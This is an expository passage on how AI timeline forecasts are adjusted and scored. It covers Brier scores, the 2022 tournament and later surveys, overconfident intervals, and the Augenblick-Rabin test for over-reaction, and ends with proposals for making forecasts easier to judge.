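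Companies' public predictions also deserve less weight. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027 but thought the prediction was unlikely to come true. FutureSearch focused more on what companies did. In its review of *AI 2027* after six months, it noted that Meta was working on AI companions and advertising, and that xAI's Grok 4 was probably not speeding up xAI's research. It also argued that if Anthropic was the one company concentrating on faster internal research, it was the one most likely to slow down when risks rose. These readings of companies' priorities were impressions too, and they pointed towards a slower forecast. FutureSearch took them as light evidence for its own view.

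Some evidence is available only to a few people, so outsiders can check the arithmetic based on it but not the evidence itself. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and the AI Futures Project then made METR's conclusions the biggest influence on its November forecast. In August, Kokotajlo had also used Greenblatt's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up research work.

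Finally, forecasters adjust a model's output to allow for mistakes they haven't found. Lifland has since said he was glad he had set his 2025 forecast later than the model's output, and the model did turn out to contain serious errors. In August 2026 he made a similar but smaller adjustment, because the new model had been tested more.

The adjustments for AC had all made it later, but the surprise in November pointed to an earlier date. An unknown mistake can make a forecast too slow as easily as too fast. Halstead allowed for both when he estimated the length of the takeoff. He set a six-month minimum in a quarter of his simulations. Because the model ignores the possibility that AI will speed up chip production, he also capped the takeoff in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped. The round numbers show that he was guessing.

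### The charge of asymmetry

Everyone has to use some judgement, but Tadepalli thought people's judgement leaned one way, and called their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". When METR's report came out, some people posted that the results made them feel physically ill. But there was also new evidence for slower progress. OpenAI's researchers valued the latest AI far less than a sevenfold speed-up would imply, and Google DeepMind had caught up with companies whose internal AI was supposed to keep them ahead. Forecasters who weigh evidence evenly should have moved part of the way back towards later dates.

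Tadepalli had joined the rush, then moved back after a couple of weeks of reflection. The charge is more believable because Tadepalli had made the mistake it describes, but that doesn't prove that others made it too.

The best reply is that people had been too slow to update and were catching up. Mowshowitz thought many of the November changes made up for earlier failures to update. The record of the previous 18 months supports this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had all expected too little progress, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. If most forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, we should expect most revisions to predict faster progress.

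Unequal jumps can also be rational. Suppose a forecaster gives the fast view a 30% chance of being true. Each month, a striking result has a 5% chance of appearing if the fast view is true and a 1% chance if it is false. After a month with no such result, the forecaster's probability falls only to 29%. After a month with one, it rises to 68%. The forecaster's confidence therefore falls slowly in most months and occasionally jumps, and anyone who noticed only the jumps would think the forecaster was biased.

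The forecasters have also moved their dates later at times. When Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their timelines in April 2026, they wrote, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" But their main move to later dates, in December 2025, came mostly from fixing their forecasting model. When they changed their dates mainly because of new evidence about AI, in April and November 2026, they moved them earlier. Greenblatt is a better example of updating in both directions, because he moved his dates later when a new AI model disappointed him and earlier when newer ones impressed him.

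Catching up can explain why people revised their dates so much in November, but it can't justify ignoring evidence for slower progress. OpenAI's survey and DeepMind's recovery are positive evidence of this kind, unlike a quiet month. A forecaster who takes the two results seriously should visibly adjust their dates, though perhaps only slightly, since both have other possible explanations.

It is too early to fault the AI Futures Project on this point. OpenAI published its survey eight days after the group's November forecast, and DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on the same day as the survey. The group's next update will be the first that can take both into account. If the group discusses them but doesn't change its dates, it should explain why METR's guess about one company moved those dates by a year or more and these results didn't move them at all.

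## Testing whether these judgements are calibrated

One can test whether someone reacts sensibly to evidence by comparing their past probability estimates with what happened. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage they use.

### Scoring probabilities

Calibration alone isn't worth much. Someone who knows that half of the events on a list will happen can give every one of them 50% and be perfectly calibrated, without helping anyone tell them apart. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average of

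(*p* − outcome)²

where *p* is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose three people forecast the same 20 events. Eight of the first ten events happen, and two of the other ten.

| Forecaster | Probability for each of the first ten | Probability for each of the other ten | Brier score |
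| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uninformed | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Calibrated | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 5% | 0.18 |

The overconfident forecaster sorts the events just as well as the calibrated one but pays more for each of the four surprises.

Exaggerating doesn't help. If an event's true chance is *q*, the average score for saying *p* is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The second term is the part of the score that even an ideal forecaster can't avoid.

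### Events that happen only once

If one forecaster gives SAR an 80% chance of arriving in 2027, another gives it 20%, and it arrives, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.64, where lower is better. But this one result favours the first forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only 4, because events with a 20% chance do happen. Forecasts of TED-AI by 2035 may not be resolved for years, and a government that waits for the result will get it too late to use in deciding whose advice to follow.

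The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, tried to address this problem with reciprocal scoring (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). For questions about the distant future, it rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would answer. This gives forecasters a reason to think hard, but they all score well if they all make the same mistake.

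The usual approach is to score people on questions that resolve within a year or two and hope that the skill carries over to longer-range ones. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the tournament's organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the early questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Knowing who had been accurate therefore didn't help in choosing between their long-run views. The comparison covered risks, though, and the result might be different for forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

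### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran for four months with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time of the follow-up, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Three of these concerned AI's scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY). A fourth concerned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI won in July 2025.

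| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58 when these forecasts are scored as answers to four yes-or-no questions. Both groups would have done much better by answering 50% every time.

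They did not generally underestimate technological progress. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two very simple programs, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such programs. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

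The superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for an AI that could pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test. The AI experts' median was 2046, but only nine of them answered.

Some of the long-run forecasts are inconsistent, so we can fault them before their dates arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median was a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because any such year before 2070 also comes before 2100. Hadshar noted that one question's economic definition of transformative AI was the same as the other's growth threshold, so people seem to have answered differently because of the wording.

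### A good year for benchmark forecasts

A group with much shorter timelines did better. Epoch AI analysed a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, in which 421 people made forecasts about AI for the end of 2025. Most had worked in AI for five years or less, if at all, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | Latest value in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
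| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion a year | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
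| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast may be less astonishing than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and anyone who knew that would have found the question much easier. On SWE-bench, o3 had already reached 71.7%.

The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. The $4.7 billion baseline was partly out of date, because OpenAI's share of it came from August 2024. But starting from the correct $6.4 billion and assuming threefold growth, at the high end of what people said they were extrapolating, would still have given only $19 billion, because revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

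Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in four areas. OpenAI dropped one area and raised its ratings in the other three, for which the median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%. Those three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always saying 50%, though with only three questions that could easily be bad luck.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally good at predicting the next year's benchmark scores. As Epoch AI pointed out, Lifland and Erdil disagree largely about what benchmark results imply about real work, and the accuracy of their benchmark forecasts can't settle that.

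### Ranges that were too narrow

A 90% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the answer. Carlini (2025), who studies the security of AI systems, collected these intervals from his readers for 30 questions about 2027 and 2030. It was too early to grade the answers, but he could already tell that the intervals were too narrow. For one question, readers predicted what share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a programming competition. No possible answer lay inside more than half of their intervals, so at most half of the readers could be right, when 90% should be.

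He found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought language models were a fad. At least a few readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. By November 2026 Anthropic was worth more than three times the top of that range.

These people answered casually and had nothing to lose by being wrong. But anyone who had no idea could have given a range of 0 to 100%, and hardly anyone seems to have done so.

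### Hits without probabilities

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Of 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partly right predictions count as half.

Neither percentage measures calibration, because the predictions came without probabilities. A 48% hit rate would show excellent calibration if the writers gave each prediction an even chance, but poor calibration if they were 80% sure. The hit rate also depends on how bold the predictions are, and the report says it avoids safe ones. Its writers grade their own predictions, though they publish a reason for every verdict.

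Their errors are mostly about timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this took until about 2022. Anyone who judges a short timeline should expect similar errors, since a forecaster can understand where AI is going and still misjudge the timing by years.

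### Eighteen months of surprises

Todd scored his own forecasts as well as other people's. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most people on the same panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that.

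He was closer on other forecasts. He expected an 80% time horizon of about six hours at the end of 2026, which still looked plausible in October, and his forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out too high. Three of the five outcomes he formally forecast fell inside his intervals. If those were 80% intervals, a calibrated person would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time, so these two misses alone don't prove he was overconfident.

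AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In December 2024, the median estimate from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians could take several years to validate the result. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

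Todd blames two mistakes for his slow forecasts. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he often guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as tiny, though on the curve that scores usually follow, it is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that his forecasts improved.

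Experts and superforecasters still underestimated the pace of AI progress in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be about three and a half hours. The survey was still open on 8 May when METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same experts' median forecast for the arrival of AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2050.

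Forecasts of AI have been too slow in some areas but not in others, so adding speed to all of them is not a reliable correction. It would have worked for the benchmarks and revenue of 2025 and 2026. But the survey respondents of 2025 overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern, and Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have much effect on GDP or employment. Someone who has already moved their dates forward because of past surprises shouldn't do it again for the same reason.

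### How many surprises were there?

Faster progress in language models would raise all four AI results in the 2022 tournament together. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

At the other extreme, suppose that if AI wins Olympiad gold, it is certain to get the other three scores too. Then the chance of all four is the chance of the gold medal, 2.3%. That would still be embarrassing for the superforecasters, but they would have made one mistake about the speed of AI instead of four separate ones.

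This applies to successes too. Twenty AI questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as two independent questions, by the same formula for correlated estimates that applied to the AI Futures Project's three methods. Somebody who assumed in early 2025 that AI would go very fast would have done well on most of Todd's list, but their record wouldn't show whether they knew why.

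A season of scored questions can also fail to show which of two groups forecasts better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on the website Metaculus. The professionals scored an average of 0.26 points more per question, but this difference was tiny compared with the variation between questions. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

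Fame makes a forecaster's record harder to interpret, because people hear about forecasters after a success. Suppose 200 people write detailed stories about AI. Ten of them have real foresight and a 50% chance of a striking success, and the other 190 have a 5% chance. On average, five of the writers with foresight and nine or ten of the others will succeed. A writer who has had a striking success therefore has about a 34% chance of having foresight, up from 5% before the success, but is still more likely to have been lucky.

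Astral Codex Ten introduced the *AI 2027* team partly through its past successes, citing Kokotajlo's 2021 story and Lifland's first place in a forecasting programme run by RAND, an American research institute. Both are better evidence than one lucky prediction, because Kokotajlo's story contained many predictions and Lifland's ranking depends on many questions that someone else scored. These records are good reasons to listen to both men, but readers can't use them to decide which of the two to believe, and at the start of 2026 their median forecasts for the arrival of AGI were four years apart.

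The Forecasting Research Institute wants to identify the people on its current panel who were most accurate about AI benchmarks and see what they believe about other topics. That would be more relevant than the 2022 comparison, whose early questions also covered climate and nuclear weapons. But if forecasters with short and long timelines again predict benchmarks equally well, this comparison won't narrow the range of dates.

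### A test for over-reaction

Another approach is to look at how someone's probabilities change, without asking whether the forecasts came true. An exchange in the comments on Astral Codex Ten shows why this would be useful. One reader suspected that "social pressures and vibes" had shaped Cotra's 2020 forecast, and pointed out that her later revision moved in the same direction as the general mood. Scott Alexander replied that she had used the only existing study of algorithmic progress, which left little room to adjust that number. The reader answered that her revision changed about five things, so she had plenty of room to adjust the others. Neither could prove their case, and the same suspicion could apply to almost any forecast.

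One test uses only a forecaster's stated probabilities. Forecasters shouldn't expect their probability for a fixed event to rise or fall on average. Someone who says 30% today but expects, on average, to say 40% next month should already say 40%.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a second condition from this one. They measured uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is the unavoidable part of the Brier score. It is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. If a person updates correctly then, on average,

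sum of squared changes in *p* = fall in *p*(1 − *p*)

To see why, let *p* be today's probability and *p*′ tomorrow's. The squared change minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′)

and the right-hand side averages zero, because *p*′ is on average equal to *p*. In words, people who keep changing their minds should be getting more certain as they go.

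Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and someone forecasting the chance of two heads.

| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Sum of squared changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The last column averages 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75, although each row is above or below it.

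Now take an invented forecaster who publishes the chance that SAR will exist by the end of 2028:

30% → 20% → 40% → 25% → 60% → 45%

The squared changes are 0.01, 0.04, 0.0225, 0.1225 and 0.0225, which add up to about 0.22. Uncertainty rose by 0.04, from 0.21 to 0.25, when it should have fallen by 0.22. This person seems to overreact to the news.

The invented series is still weak evidence, because an honest forecaster who happened to live through contradictory news could easily produce it. For a forecast that starts at 30%, the sum of squared changes should average at most 0.21, so it can exceed 4.2 no more than 5% of the time. The forecaster's sum is only 0.22. The 4.2 limit is very cautious. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the same method gives a limit of 5, while simulations put the real cutoff nearer 1.3. Even reaching 1.3 would take about 33 changes of 20 points each.

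The test becomes useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people's probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices on a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment, and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The first error makes beliefs move too much for the certainty gained, and the second makes them move too little. If a forecaster makes both, they could partly cancel out, so even a large sample could hide them. If AI forecasters are like other people, they probably overreact to each new model and underreact to the few results that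 ought to change their minds.

### Why published timelines resist the test

The test requires repeated probability estimates for the same fixed event, but people who forecast AI timelines usually publish a median date. A median can move in a predictable direction even when the forecaster has made no mistake.

The invented forecast with a 2028 mode, from the start of this reference, shows how far a median can move just because the milestone hasn't arrived. In January 2027 its median is the end of 2031. Suppose two years pass without the milestone or any other news. The forecaster removes the 25% probability on 2027 and 2028 and scales up the rest, which moves the median by more than five and a half years, to August 2037. The forecaster could have said in advance that there was a 75% chance of this happening. In the other 25% of cases, the milestone arrives within those two years and there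 is no new median to publish.

Average dates don't help test calibration either. Big swings in a probability are suspicious because it can't go outside 0 and 100%, but a date has no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin proved that any series of average values, however much they swing, could come from someone updating correctly if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. Forecasts of AI are spread very widely, with 90th percentiles as late as 2085.

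The AI Futures Project has published some full distributions, so in principle someone could track the probability it gives to a milestone by a fixed date. But the main milestone has changed twice, from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder and then, when Lifland and colleagues updated their forecast in November 2026, to SAR. Each change had a sensible reason, but the forecasts before and after it can't be compared directly because they are for different milestones.

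The condition attached to the forecasts has changed as well. Since the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August, the dates explicitly assume no deliberate slowdown. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of SAR by the end of 2028 on that assumption, and a 30% chance that a deliberate slowdown delays it beyond then. Their ordinary forecast is

0.7 × 0.5 = 35%

If they publish 35% in one update and 50% in the next only because they changed the question, they will seem to have changed their minds by 15 points.

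There are also far too few revisions for the test. Augenblick and Rabin advise against pooling forecasts for it until the squared changes add up to at least 3, which would take 75 changes of 20 percentage points. Kokotajlo and Lifland have each made about four major updates since *AI 2027*. Several of these moved the dates earlier, which could mean the two forecasters react too slowly, but four updates each are too few to tell.

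The Forecasting Research Institute has data closer to what the test requires. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be in 2040, on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. One rise doesn't prove that the first ratings were too low, because all 264 people saw the same nine months of news. If the average keeps rising in every later round, the forecasters could have foreseen the trend and should have raised their ratings further at the start.

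### What would make the forecasts easier to judge

The simplest improvement is to choose signposts in advance and give each one a probability. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) graded ten such forecasts that August, two each for logistics, video, mathematics, game design and game playing. The author had given AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. One of the easier tasks was to play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game, without special training, as well as a typical ten-year-old.

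A calibrated person should get about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. But that person would get all five easier ones 33% of the time, so one year's results are weak evidence of calibration. The method becomes informative if many people repeat it every year with questions on varied topics. The author also relied heavily on two AI models for grading, which saves work, but someone should check the verdicts that the score depends on.

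Signposts are most useful when forecasters make different predictions about them. Adding another benchmark that everyone expects AI to master would improve calibration scores but would not help resolve the disagreement about takeoff.

If forecasters published full distributions, people could start scoring a timeline before the milestone arrives. At the end of each year, whether the milestone has arrived can be a separate question, scored with the Brier score. In the example below, the first forecaster has the invented distribution that peaks in 2028, the second is a sceptic, and the milestone arrives in 2029.

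| By the end of | First forecaster | Score | Sceptic | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.00 |
| 2028 | 25% | 0.06 | 5% | 0.00 |
| 2029 | 36% | 0.41 | 9% | 0.83 |
| 2030 | 44% | 0.31 | 14% | 0.74 |

The sceptic is slightly ahead for two years and then falls far behind, which a pair of medians couldn't show. But all the rows in the table concern the same event, so the first forecaster may just have been lucky.

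Bets make people careful about what they say, but ordinary bets work badly here. A forecaster who expects superintelligence to make money worthless, or to kill everyone, gains nothing by winning afterwards. The sceptic can pay first instead. Suppose the sceptic hands over $100 now, and the forecaster repays $300 if SAR hasn't arrived by the end of 2028. Ignoring interest, and assuming the money is worthless to the forecaster after SAR, the forecaster should accept if

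$100 > $300 × (1 − *p*)

which means a probability above two-thirds. The sceptic should offer the bet if their own probability is below two-thirds. A forecaster who refuses might have a lower probability than they claim, or might just dislike debt. Bets also reveal only which side of a line someone is on, so it takes several at different odds to pin down a probability.

Lifland and Kokotajlo chose how to average their grades for *AI 2027* after seeing the data, and the method they rejected would have given a higher speed. Outside graders would not be tempted to favour their own forecast, but they could still choose a bad method. It matters more that the forecasters write down the predictions, weights and averaging method before the results come in.

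Personal impressions that go into the models, such as Kokotajlo and colleagues' view of how impressive Opus 4.6 was or staff estimates of their own uplift, are harder to test. For uplift, asking staff about trade-offs, as OpenAI did with its researchers, is better than asking them to estimate it as a multiple.

A company could also test the answers by offering a few teams a choice between keeping the newest AI for a month and switching to an older model in exchange for 50% more computing power for experiments. If people who report enormous gains from AI choose the extra computing power, forecasters should stop including those gains in their forecasts.
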